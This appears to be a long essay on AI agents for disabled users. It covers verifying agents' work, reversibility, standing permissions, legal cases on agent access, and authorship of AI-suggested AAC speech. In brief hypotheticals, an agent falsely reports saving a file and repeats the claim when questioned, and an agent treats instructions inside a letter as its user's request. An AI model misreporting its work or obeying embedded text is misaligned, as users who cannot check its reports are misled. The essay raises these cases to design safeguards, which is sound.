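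The ways to check an agent's work may also be inaccessible. Developers often explain a model's output with a heatmap, which colours the parts of a picture that influenced it. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes explainable AI as still predominantly visual, and *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites research by disabled researchers who ran into inaccessible checking tools themselves. A link to the source may not help either, because a blind reader may not be able to check an answer practically by opening a data file or the original PDF (*Beyond Alternative Text*, 2026).

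### A second model as checker

Nine of the 12 people in the spreadsheet study gave one AI's work to another AI for comparison. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) describes a system that made such comparisons easier. The system collected nine descriptions of a picture, three from each of three models, and summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Fifteen blind and low-vision people used it to look for unreliable statements.

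Participants picked out an average of 0.53 unreliable statements per picture when they had a single description, and 2.62 when they had the summary and a combined description showing the variations. Their rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale. Across all participants, correct detections of wrong or speculative statements rose from 18 to 91, while false alarms rose from 5 to 13. The lower trust was appropriate because the researchers had chosen pictures that were difficult to describe. With easy pictures, false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the statements flagged.

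Comparing models' answers reveals an error only when the answers differ. Suppose two models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and always give the same answer when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2 percent of the time. If each model shares half its errors with the other, that rises to about 5.6 percent. Perera and colleagues saw the practical effect when agreement between models gave participants false confidence.

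The second model also needs its own evidence, because it cannot detect from the first agent's report alone that nobody pressed Save. In the spreadsheet study, the image-description tools worked from screenshots, so they could miss errors further down the sheet.

### Explanations that raise trust

Ten of the 12 spreadsheet users said that seeing an AI's reasoning helped them feel confident in its answer. The study did not test whether seeing the reasoning helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), with crowd workers who judged reviews and answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

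Tone can have a similar effect. One participant in the study of picture descriptions trusted a chart description because it sounded factual and contained no "perhaps", even though it had factual errors. Perera and colleagues also found that people tended to put too much trust in tools with accessible, reputable interfaces. Better accessibility could therefore make a wrong answer more convincing, which is a reason to improve the checking tools along with the interface.

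An explanation is more useful for judging an answer when it includes something the user can test. Oskar cannot test "I compared all the tariffs carefully and chose the best one," but he may remember one of the numbers in "This tariff costs £61 a month, and your last bill was £74."

### When the explanation is also the agent's work

A user who can't check the agent's work often can't check its explanation either. An agent that didn't press Save may still report that it saved the file, and asking it "Are you sure?" may only produce the same wrong answer.

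Some evidence of what an agent did can come from other sources. A shop can send a confirmation email straight to the user, who opens it with her own screen reader. Ordinary software can record each click, as the diary study's program did, and a record with no click on Save would contradict an agent's report that it saved a file. But few people want to listen to forty clicks, and an agent that summarizes them could introduce new errors. A short, fixed message written by the program itself, such as "File saved at 10:42", avoids both problems.

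Users can also spot-check the agent's reports, but one person learns slowly this way. If one report in twenty is false and Oskar thoroughly checks one task in five, he will catch a false report about once in every hundred tasks. He may trust the agent for weeks before he catches the first one.

People have always relied on reports they can't check, such as when a sighted neighbour reads out their post. But they can get to know the neighbour and ask someone else to read the same letter. Similarly, a person or record outside the agent can confirm its result. Where neither is available and a mistake could be dangerous, the agent should not offer a confident explanation instead. If it cannot reliably read the dose on a label, Hu and colleagues would have it ask for another photo, and send the user to a pharmacist if that does not help.

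## How can a user undo an action or withdraw the agent's permission?

When Oskar learns that his agent has made a mistake, he needs a way to correct it. If the agent acted under a permission he gave months ago, he may also want to withdraw that permission.

### Degrees of reversibility

An agent can undo some actions alone. Others take effort from the user or need someone else's agreement, and some are permanent.

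| Who can undo it | Shopping | Benefits form | Message | Medical booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | Take an item out of the basket | Correct an answer in a saved draft | Delete an unsent draft | Let go of a slot it has not confirmed |
| The user, with effort | Pack a coat and post it back | Phone the office to correct an address | Explain a mistaken message to a friend | Call the clinic and change the time |
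| Someone else, if they agree | Refund a coat after the return period | Reopen a claim she withdrew | Delete a photo from their own phone | Give back a slot she cancelled |
| Nobody | Bring back a concert she missed | Make the office forget a diagnosis it has read | Make a friend forget a secret | Recover the months lost by missing a scan |

An action usually gets harder to undo as time passes. Suppose Oskar asks for a navy coat and his agent orders a brown one. The agent can cancel the order for two hours, until the shop packs it. Once the coat is delivered, Oskar has 14 days to return it. After that, he gets a refund only if the shop agrees to give one.

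This assumes that Oskar knows the coat is brown. If he first learns this from a cousin at the wedding, three weeks after delivery, the return period did not help him. The way to undo an action also has to be accessible. A returns page with unlabelled buttons may stop Oskar, and a phone-only cancellation line is no use to someone who cannot speak. In *Accessibility and the agentic web* (2025), Léonie Watson, a blind accessibility specialist, describes buying clothes online as an exercise in "buy six things and return five". The customer has to do the work of returning them, even though the shop may consider the purchases reversible.

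### Classifying actions by their effects

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a page, and those that are restorable, compensable (a further step at a known cost leads to an acceptable result), hard to recover, or irreversible. An action is restorable only if the agent has a full record of how things were, can put them back without another person's help, and can do so before any outsider has seen or acted on the change. For example, a saved copy of a letter to a landlord meets the first condition, but the action is no longer restorable once the landlord has read the letter.

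They applied the classes to 536 agent tools, such as those for editing files or handling payments. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, the new ratings matched the old ones for 75 of 148 tools and put 67 in a less reversible class. The count also doesn't measure how often agents use each tool. Still, it gives little support to the idea that an agent can act freely and fix its mistakes afterwards.

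Undoing an agent's work within the software may not undo its effects elsewhere. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always remove information from an agent's working memory, but can only partly reverse changes in the outside world. For example, deleting an agent's memory of emailing a landlord does not recall the email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over time, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back, and even fewer could undo something like a payment.

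### Holding an action back

Mistakes are easiest to undo before they reach anyone else. An agent can write a message as a draft and leave the user to send it. It can also leave a benefits form for the user to submit if the website lets people save their answers. Unsaved answers may be lost if the tab closes. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a box with formatting tools came back in none of the three. Pages that saved after every change restored everything.

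A **staged commit** extends this to a whole task. The agent completes every step that has no outside effect, then carries out the rest together after the user approves. For Ines's trip to her sister's, it could choose the train, fill in the request for help at the station and find a hotel before paying for anything. She then reviews the whole plan once instead of approving each part separately, but the last wheelchair space may be taken before she approves.

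With **delayed sending**, the agent waits a set time before sending a finished message. The delay has to be long enough for Ines to reach the cancel button.

### Putting things back

A **snapshot** is a copy of a file or record that the agent saves before changing it. If the user dislikes the change, the agent restores the copy. Suppose the agent rearranges Oskar's household budget on Monday, and his sister adds the new rent on Tuesday. Restoring Monday's copy on Wednesday would remove both the agent's changes and the new rent. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this failure. Whenever someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the old copy erased the later work.

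A safer method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent changed. In tests, it kept later edits made to a different paragraph. When the agent's edit and a later edit were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

Agents cannot take snapshots of other people's systems, so they use **compensating actions**, new actions that offset earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) traces this approach in recent agents to the Saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described for databases in 1987. For Ines's trip, it would work like this:

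1. Before each booking, the agent records how to cancel it and what that would cost.
2. It books the train, then the help at the station.
3. The hotel turns out to have no accessible room.
4. The agent cancels in reverse order, first the help and then the train.

Ines may still lose a €12 cancellation fee. If one booking is non-refundable, the agent should make it last, once the others are certain.

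Compensation works less well for messages. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of following a mistaken notification with a cancellation message. That may be fine for a restaurant, but if an agent messages Ines's sister by mistake and then apologizes without asking Ines, it has sent two messages that Ines did not choose. The same paper sensibly requires the undo screen to show in advance which steps the system can restore and to mark the effects it cannot. A blind user would need those marks in text.

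**Spending limits** reduce how much there is to undo. If an agent may spend €60 a week on groceries and Ines notices an error after three weeks, she has lost at most €180. A limit of €60 per purchase would not cap her total loss, because the agent could make any number of purchases. Limits can also fail when several agents work for one person. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that two agents that may each make one purchase can together make two. Ines needs one budget for the whole task, and each agent has to reserve its share before spending it.

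Better undo tools may not spare the user many questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary tasks under a policy that required the agent to ask before any action that could not easily be undone, with extra checks on sending data out. The agent would have paused 1,904 times. Letting the agent copy a file before adding to it removed one of those pauses.

### What the law offers

A cooling-off period lets a buyer cancel without giving a reason. This suits agents' mistakes because the buyer does not have to show who made the error. In the EU and the UK, people who buy goods online from a business usually have 14 days from delivery to cancel. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their sites, which should spare many people a phone call. But the right does not cover some purchases, including fresh food, goods made to order, hotel rooms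 for specific dates and most train tickets. The US federal cooling-off rule covers some sales at people's homes but not online purchases.

The American uniform act that lets electronic agents form contracts also has a separate rule for errors. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* lets a person escape the effect of an error she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have benefited from it. For example, Ines might type 11 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering system that has no confirmation page.

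If Ines asks for one bottle and her own agent orders eleven, the rule does not clearly cover her, because she did not make the error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more broadly, as letting people avoid an agent's purchase if they had no chance to correct a mistake. Even on that reading, Ines could lose. A comment printed with Colorado's version, *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 24-71.3-110*, says the rule encourages sellers to add a confirmation screen. Most shops have one, and her agent would have clicked through it. The shop could argue that the screen gave her a chance to correct the order, even though she never saw it.

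A 2024 model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the UN body for trade law, deals with the problem more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. Another article would stop the other party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. A shop might have to check an order for 400 bottles from a woman living alone, but an order for eleven would probably stand. A country has to adopt the model law before anyone there can rely on it.

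None of these rules corrects a benefits claim or restores a medical appointment. Those have their own procedures and deadlines. In Britain, a claimant usually has one month to ask for a benefits decision to be reconsidered, so she could lose that right if an agent files away the official letter without telling her.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission lets an agent act without asking each time. It saves Ines a lot of work with her switch, but she may forget that she gave it, or her circumstances may change.

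Developers often define permissions by tool, such as "may send email". That permission would let Ines's agent tell a friend she is running late, but also give notice on her flat. Wei and Xiong propose defining permissions by their effects: what the agent may read, what it may disclose and to whom, what it may change, and how much it may spend. Ines might allow her agent to "order groceries from Mill Lane Foods, up to €60 a week, until the end of March". Their paper sets out a model but does not measure how well it works in use.

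Expiry dates limit the harm from forgotten permissions, but renewing permissions takes time. If Ines has twelve standing permissions and needs 45 seconds to renew each one, a monthly review takes her nine minutes, or almost two hours a year. She may need to review access to her bank account every month but permission to buy groceries only once a year. Permissions she no longer uses can expire without a prompt, just as Android already removes permissions from apps that people have not opened for months.

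A review should also tell the user what the agent has done with the permission: "You let me spend up to €60 a week at Mill Lane Foods. I have ordered nine times since January and spent €412. Do you want to keep this permission?" If she does not answer, the agent should go back to asking before each order. It should not stop ordering altogether, because a lapsed permission to reorder catheters could leave her without them while she is in hospital.

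### Withdrawing permission

When a user withdraws a permission, the agent should stop the current task at a safe point, cancel anything it has scheduled, give up its access to her accounts and report what it has already done. It also has to pass the withdrawal on to other agents that have her information. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, describe a trip in which the user's agent passes her name and dates to a travel agent, which passes them to a hotel agent. She may know about only the first transfer. Revoking access later does not retrieve information that the other agents already have.

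Withdrawing permission is harder for someone whose speech varies. Len, a hypothetical man with Parkinson's disease, speaks clearly in the morning, but by late afternoon his software often gets his words wrong. At ten he tells his agent to order a new armchair. At five he changes his mind and says "stop", which the software transcribes as "shop".

Len therefore needs a way to stop the agent that he can use even on his worst afternoon, such as a large physical switch. The agent could also pause whenever he makes a sound it cannot interpret. Some of those pauses would be unnecessary, but delaying an armchair does little harm. An unclear instruction should be enough to stop the agent, which can then wait for a clear one before it resumes.

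In common law systems, an ordinary power of attorney traditionally ends when the person who gave it loses mental capacity, so people make enduring powers to keep the arrangement in place when they need it most. If an agent's standing permissions ended in the same way, a woman with early dementia could lose her grocery deliveries on a bad day, and software would have to judge her capacity. A better arrangement would keep routine permissions in force, let her stop them at any time, and have a person she trusts review them with her.

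### When an earlier instruction conflicts with a present wish

A person with a mental illness can write a psychiatric advance directive while well, stating which treatments she would accept or refuse in a crisis. Few people write one without help. In a North Carolina trial with 469 patients, Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006) found that 61 percent of those offered a guided session completed a directive, compared with 3 percent of the others.

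A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, tells others to follow it even if the person who wrote it objects at the time. The second name comes from the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed written answers from 565 people with bipolar disorder in the UK. Eighty-two percent supported such directives, most of them because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Twelve percent rejected the directives.

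The argument for following the earlier instruction is that the person knows from experience how she acts during an episode and how it harms her. If others ignore the directive as soon as she objects, it cannot serve its purpose. The argument against is that she may have changed her mind for good reasons, which others may dismiss as symptoms. Someone also has to decide when the episode has begun, which brings back the capacity test that the UN disability committee rejects.

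In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), a federal appeals court struck down part of a law that let the state override the advance directives of patients in compulsory psychiatric care, holding that it discriminated against people with mental illness. The ruling does not settle what to do when the patient herself now wants the opposite of what she wrote.

Maeve, a hypothetical woman with bipolar disorder, once spent €6,000 in a week during a manic episode. In March she tells her agent to hold any purchase over €200 for 48 hours, even if she insists. In June, at two in the morning, she asks the agent to buy a €900 bicycle and ignore the rule. She may be manic again, or she may have found a good price, and the agent cannot reliably tell which.

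The hold is still reasonable because it depends on the price, which the agent can check, and not on a guess about Maeve's mental state. It also only delays the purchase, and Maeve can still buy the bicycle herself. She can cancel the rule, so the agent does not become her guardian, but the cancellation takes effect only after 48 hours because the rule would not bind her if she could cancel it immediately. The same hold would be much more restrictive for somebody like Ines, who may have no other practical way to shop, so she would need another way to place the order, perhaps through her attendant.

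The case is harder if Maeve also wrote, "Message my sister if I start buying things at night, even if I tell you not to," and in June she tells the agent not to send the message. Maeve could not take the message back once her sister had read it, and it would reveal something about her health against her present wish. The agent should probably not send it, although some people would want that protection and might later regret that the agent hadn't sent the message. Maeve could instead ask her sister to check in with her regularly, so that a person who knows her makes the judgment.

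### Who else can instruct the agent

**Guardians** and court-appointed representatives may have legal authority over some of the user's affairs, and their authority over the agent should go no further. For example, Declan's agent should not block a friend's number at a representative's request, because an Irish court could not grant that power. The agent should also tell Declan about any change a representative makes, so that he can challenge it.

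A **relative with the password** has no such authority, but the agent may be unable to tell the difference. Suppose Aoife set up Declan's tablet and knows his login. If she types "cancel the house viewing in Cork", the agent will treat this as Declan's instruction, and its records will show that he cancelled. The company could give Aoife her own login, with limited powers and a record of her requests. This helps honest relatives most, because somebody who wants to control Declan can keep using his password. The bank may not help either, because under US rules on electronic payments, if a customer gives someone a debit card, that person's payments generally count as authorized until the customer tells the bank otherwise.

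A care provider might supply the same agent to every resident and keep the administrator account. Its staff could then block purchases after 9 p.m. or read a resident's complaint about them. The provider can fairly set rules for its own doors and kitchen, but a resident's shopping and messages are her own business, so she should control the agent's access to them. The Irish limits on care staff acting as supporters address the same conflict of interest.

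The **vendor** can change every user's agent at once. An update might change how the agent interprets "something cheap", or the company might end the product. Wei and Xiong argue that systems should check a tool's effects again when its version changes. The vendor could also notify a user which of her rules the update might affect. She should be able to download her rules in a form that another agent can read, so that she doesn't have to write them again with a switch if she leaves the vendor.

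If an agent reads a letter that includes the words "also copy Bob", it may treat them as a request from its user. Wei and Xiong consider this a problem of authority, because a document can inform the agent's decisions but should not count as permission for anything.

### Websites that block agents

A website can also stop a user's agent from acting at all. In *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Parvez (2026) explains that some sites block agents for security reasons or mistake them for programs that copy content, while others exclude them deliberately.

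The main legal dispute concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon with the user's own account. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' password-protected accounts, but stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the order on August 4. According to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the court reasoned that the computer fraud law at issue concerns access by a person and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. In September, the court declined Amazon's request to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

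The ruling treats what the assistant does as the user's own act, much as people treat a dictated letter. But the ruling is narrow. It depended partly on Comet working through the browser on the user's computer, so it may not protect agents that run in the cloud, such as Dots. A footnote also leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users instead.

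Amazon has since relied on those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Amazon blocked Meta's Muse and showed customers a message that an unauthorized agent violated its conditions of use. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Digiday reports that Amazon is testing its own agent, "Buy For Me", which buys from other companies' websites.

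In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, argued that users cannot pass on their access to password-protected areas when the site forbids it. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* warns that Amazon's theory could also reach screen readers. Unlike a shopping agent, a screen reader does not choose products, and it does not usually send account details to another company. Ines's agent is more like an attendant who orders for her while she watches. If she may use an attendant, a ban on software that does the same job under her direction needs a justification, such as a security risk.

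*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes requiring websites to admit agents that meet certified standards, including clear authorization by the user, a record of the agent's actions, and a way for the user to revoke access. Websites could still refuse other agents. In the paper's economic model, this works better than leaving the decision entirely to the website or to the user, though the simulations are only illustrative. Certification should apply to all users' agents, because an exemption for disabled people alone would make Ines disclose her disability to every shop. It would also have to be cheap enough for small makers of assistive software.

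Until the law is clearer, an agent that a site blocks should tell its user and offer to continue somewhere else. If the agent disguises itself to get in, the user may be the one who has broken the site's terms. A site can also block an agent that has already placed an order. The user then has to cancel the order herself, on a site she may be unable to use.

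## Whose words are they when an AI helps someone speak?

Some AAC devices now suggest whole sentences and say them aloud, and listeners take those sentences as the user's own opinions, promises and jokes. This matters a great deal to people who talk through these devices, because they can't take back a sentence once someone has heard it, whereas an agent can cancel an order.

### The pressure of time

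AAC users typically compose 12 to 18 words a minute, while other people speak 125 to 185 (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, *I, Robot?*, 2026). *What I Think about When I Type about Talking* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025) gives lower rates for some input methods, with 8 to 10 words a minute for people who type with one finger or their eyes and about 1.7 for people who scan with a switch. A twelve-word sentence takes about five seconds to say, 80 seconds to type at nine words a minute, and seven minutes with a switch. In conversation, a pause of more than three seconds feels awkward.

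Many people who use AAC cope with the slow pace of composing by saying less. Gavin Clifton, an author who uses AAC, describes in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait* how he deletes what he has written because the conversation has moved on, or falls back on a short saved phrase. He answers critics who worry that AI will make disabled people sound inauthentic by saying that the man who built every sentence letter by letter while the banter raced ahead "wasn't the authentic me". A fair judgment of AI suggestions would compare them with what the user would have managed to say in the time she had, which may have been nothing.

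Time pressure also makes suggestions hard to refuse. Nadia, a hypothetical woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, types with her eyes at nine words a minute. A friend asks if she is coming to Friday's quiz, and her device suggests "I'd love to!" She would rather say "Only if Karen isn't asking the questions." Typing that would take her 47 seconds, while accepting the suggestion would take two. If she accepts it, we learn only that she found it good enough given the 45 seconds it saved, not that it was what she wanted to say.

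Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) suggest in *It's Complicated* that a tired user may accept longer predictions more often, and that a device could respond by offering more of them. This would spare her effort, but the device would then supply most of her words when she is least able to check them.

### From the next word to the whole reply

Word prediction offers a few likely next words, and the user picks one or keeps typing. Abbreviation expansion produces a whole sentence from the first letters of its words. A user might type "iwtgh" for "I want to go home", but the same letters also fit "I went to get her", so a language model uses the conversation to estimate which is more likely. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) describes SpeakFaster, a system of this kind. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes were 29 to 60 percent faster with it than with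 conventional methods.

Other systems build a sentence from keywords. In *KWickChat* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), two judges rated such sentences, and the best one in each exchange got a median of 4 out of 5. Even when judges rate a sentence highly, only the speaker knows whether it is what she meant.

A device can also listen to the other person and write a reply before the user has entered anything. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) simulated this with ChatGPT in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*. When they mentioned rain, it answered that rain can be cozy but also gloomy, and when they mentioned a pub crawl, it replied enthusiastically. The replies read well, but they don't depend on whether the user likes rain or pubs. They compare such replies with facilitated communication, a discredited technique in which a helper guides a person's hand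 over a letterboard.

Annalu Waller and her colleagues took a different approach with GenieTalk, a prototype that stores everything users say and suggests it again as they type. If it suggests "I went home last night in a taxi", the user can keep the first five words and add a new ending. Waller, who sometimes uses AAC herself, said, "This is the first time I feel like I'm communicating with my voice." She helped develop the system, so this is an informed opinion, not a test. GenieTalk does show that a system can make communication faster without supplying someone else's sentences. AAC users have long prepared and stored phrases before a conversation, as Beneteau (2026) notes. A stored answer takes one tap to say even though the user wrote every word, so the number of taps is a poor guide to who the author is.

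Some users depend on other people to choose their vocabulary. In *Helping or Homogenizing?* (Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues, 2025), 16 trainee speech therapists prepared picture displays for children who were learning to communicate. A child presses part of a photograph and the display speaks a word. When an AI suggested the words, the trainees worked faster, accepted most of its suggestions with few changes, and produced displays that were more alike. A child using one of these displays could choose freely among its words and still have no way to say something nobody had thought to include.

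### What users made of suggested phrases

In *The less I type, the better* (2023), Valencia, Cave and colleagues had 12 AAC users try live suggestions from a language model to extend short replies, answer questions about their lives and ask for help. Someone who typed "OK" in answer to "How is it going?" might get four choices, including "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". Participants thought the suggestions could save time and effort, and they particularly liked the help with requests. They also wanted the phrases to reflect their own style, and sometimes none of the four was suitable. A longer reply can also change the meaning. "I'm doing well, thanks" is more polite than "OK" but may be less true for someone in pain.

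Jokes are a harder test because they have to be told at the right moment. Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025), in *Why So Serious?*, interviewed seven AAC users and then built four prototypes that suggested humorous remarks. One wrote a joke automatically from the last few sentences of the conversation. The others let the user guide the joke by choosing keywords, associations with those keywords, or a particular part of the transcript. Five AAC users tried the prototypes in staged conversations about topics such as costumes and pizza.

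The version that let people pick part of the transcript best matched what they meant, but they rated it the least helpful for making jokes. Two participants liked the automatic version most because it was simple. The paper concludes that AAC users will trade some agency for speed when timing is critical. The evidence for this is thin because only four people tried the automatic version. One of them ignored its jokes, probably because his on-screen keyboard covered them. Another asked for a new joke at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own.

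One participant, asked about pineapple on pizza, let the device answer that it was "like a funky dance party in your mouth". The line may have been funny, but her friends could not tell from it whether she wanted any. When the researchers asked how well the AI had matched her intentions, she replied, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it."

### A model trained on one man's speech

An obvious remedy for generic suggestions that sound like someone else is to train a model on the user's own words. Tobias Weinberg, the lead author of *I, Robot?*, has used AAC for over a decade and tried this on himself. He usually types on his phone and shows people the screen. From November 2024 to May 2025, he did this in an app that saved his side of every conversation, a total of 19,764 messages averaging 8.5 words each.

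The recording changed how he talked. Within two weeks he noticed he was avoiding swear words, dark jokes and gossip with the doorman, partly because he did not want the model to learn them. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbour, he went back to his old notes app so the complaint would not be recorded.

He then left out messages he did not want to disclose, and a filter removed 269 that it classed as offensive, or 1.4 percent of the messages. He didn't mind losing those, because he didn't trust a model to swear at the right moment and preferred to do it himself. The paper calls the result a "well-behaved" model that reflected only the good part of his identity. His self-censorship may have had a larger effect than the filter, but it can't be measured because it includes jokes he never made.

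To train the model, the researchers cut each message after every word and had the model supply the rest. Given "hello, how", it should continue with "are you?" Training cost about $120. The finished model was right 81.2 percent of the time on its training messages and 40.3 percent on others. A gap that large suggests it had partly memorized his conversations.

For three months, Weinberg used an app that showed the model's suggestions in grey after the words he had typed. He could accept all of a suggestion or only its first few words. He accepted suggested words in 153 of 6,564 messages, or 2.3 percent, and took 7.5 words on average. If his messages were as long as before, the model supplied about one word in fifty. He rated his control over his voice at 3.94 out of 5.

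At its best, the model sounded like him. It switched between English and Argentine Spanish as he does, and in one message about his research he typed 8 of the 25 words and recognized the rest as what he would have said. Once, when he was describing a study, the model added that the study's author "later analyzed the themes in the responses". He had not planned to mention that, but it was accurate and he kept it. In other settings the model was no use, and at an airport he rejected all 130 suggestions in about two hours.

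The model also brought up private matters at the wrong time. When he began to tell his family's history, it filled in accurate details that appeared only once or twice in its training data. It brought up his religious background when he was introducing himself to someone at an academic event. The app gave the model only the message he was typing, so it had no information about who was listening. A person may be happy to discuss his religion with a close friend but not with a stranger, and a model doesn't learn that distinction just by learning what he says.

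People read his screen as he typed, so they also saw suggestions he had not accepted and sometimes took them for his own words. A private screen would prevent this, but he likes people to read along because it speeds up the conversation. Although the model supplied very little of what he said, one friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

This is one person's account, and he was also the designer. He typed 31 words a minute without suggestions, so he could reject a suggestion simply by continuing to type. Someone who types two words a minute would be under much more pressure to accept suggestions, and might let a personal model contribute far more to what she says.

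### The sound of the voice

Listeners also learn who is talking from the voice that speaks the words. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 53 AAC users in eight countries about their synthetic voices. Most found their voice adequate for practical purposes, but a majority gave it low ratings for ease of personalization. Non-binary, transgender and non-US-born respondents felt less well represented than others. The groups were small, so the survey is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

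Weinberg grew up in Argentina and lost his speech at fifteen. The Spanish voices on his first device came from Mexico and Spain, and he felt like an outsider among his friends. More than ten years later, he used software from ElevenLabs to make an Argentine voice, and felt represented by it for the first time. Then ElevenLabs updated its model, and the voice sometimes changed accent in the middle of a sentence. He had not chosen this change and could not simply return to the earlier voice.

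In *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* (2026), Beth Moulam, who uses AAC herself, raises a related worry about voices that need a subscription or an internet connection. She asks, "What can be more harmful than being silenced?"

### Brain implants and chatbots

News coverage of AAC often concentrates on brain implants. *Discussing future AAC* describes a panel of people who use AAC. Its organizers held it partly because they felt this coverage was stifling debate about other futures for AAC. But the implants do raise the question of authorship acutely.

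Bradford Smith, an American with ALS who cannot speak, was the third person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. The implant lets him move a cursor by thinking about movement, but it does not read words from his brain. In May 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that he used Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies, to draft some of his posts on the social network X. He also had an app that listened to conversations and suggested replies. When a friend wanted gift ideas for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith picked the suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, and later said he found it creative and funny.

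The magazine asked whether Smith or Musk's software was really talking. Eran Klein, a neurologist who studies the ethics of brain implants, told the magazine there is a trade-off between speed and accuracy. When people on X noticed the chatbot's style, Smith said he had used AI for the drafts and was responsible for the content. He also hoped for a model trained on his past writing.

Speech implants instead record brain activity while a person tries to speak, and software estimates which speech sounds the person is attempting. A language model then helps turn those sounds into likely words. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported that a man with ALS could communicate this way with 97.5 percent of words correct, from a vocabulary of 125,000. If errors are independent, about 78 percent of ten-word sentences would be entirely correct.

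Here the language model affects the words before the user sees any options. Suppose he tries to say "Call Zed". The brain signals favour "Zed" over "Ted" by three to one, but the language model assigns "Ted" ten times the probability of "Zed". Together they favour "Ted" by ten to three, so the device displays the wrong name with 77 percent confidence. This mistake is most likely with unusual words, including the names of people he loves. Only he can tell that the sentence is wrong, because it looks normal to everyone else.

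In 2025, Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues had the same man test a system that turned his brain activity directly into sound, without a language model to choose the words. He could stress a word, ask a question by raising his pitch and say made-up words. Listeners understood a little under 60 percent of what he said. A language model makes such a user easier to understand, but it sometimes replaces what he said with something more ordinary.

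In another 2025 study, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded speech that people only imagined. Imagining speech could be less tiring than trying to speak, but the device might pick up thoughts the user never meant to share. The researchers tested a safeguard in which decoding began only after the person imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang".

### When does a suggested sentence become the speaker's own?

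People disagree about whether a user makes a suggested sentence hers by choosing it, editing it, endorsing it afterwards or contributing enough of the words. Two of Nadia's messages are useful for comparing these views. One is the quick "I'd love to!" about the quiz. The other is a letter to her brother, who wants to sell the house they inherited. She types "not yet, need it till spring, not angry", and her device expands this into a 300-word draft. The draft is warm and clear, but it includes an offer to accept a smaller share of the money, which she never mentioned.

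**Selection** is the easiest test to meet. *Integrating AI-Enhanced AAC into the IEP*, an article about school support plans, argues that pupils keep their voice if they select, edit and approve what the AI suggests. Selecting may be enough for Nadia's reply about the quiz. If the device offered "I'd love to!", "Sorry, I can't" and "Let me type something", and she picked the first because she wants to go, the answer is hers, just as a birthday card is from the person who chose it. It would be less clearly hers if all the suggestions had said yes.

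Choosing among drafts does much less to make the letter hers. Suppose the letter settles twelve yes-or-no points, such as whether she will take less money and whether her brother may show buyers round. There are 4,096 possible combinations of answers. If the device offers her three drafts, she can decide only a few of those points by choosing one, and the model fills in the rest.

Editing is better evidence that the user paid attention. In the study of jokes, one participant made a suggested line about a costume sarcastic by adding "... or is it?" But requiring edits would be unfair, because if two people wanted exactly the same sentence, the one who can change a word in a second would count as its author and the one who needs a minute would not. In 114 of the 153 messages where Weinberg accepted a suggestion, he took every word the model offered. An edit also doesn't guarantee that the user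 checked the whole message. Nadia could correct her brother's nickname in the first line and miss the offer of money in the last paragraph.

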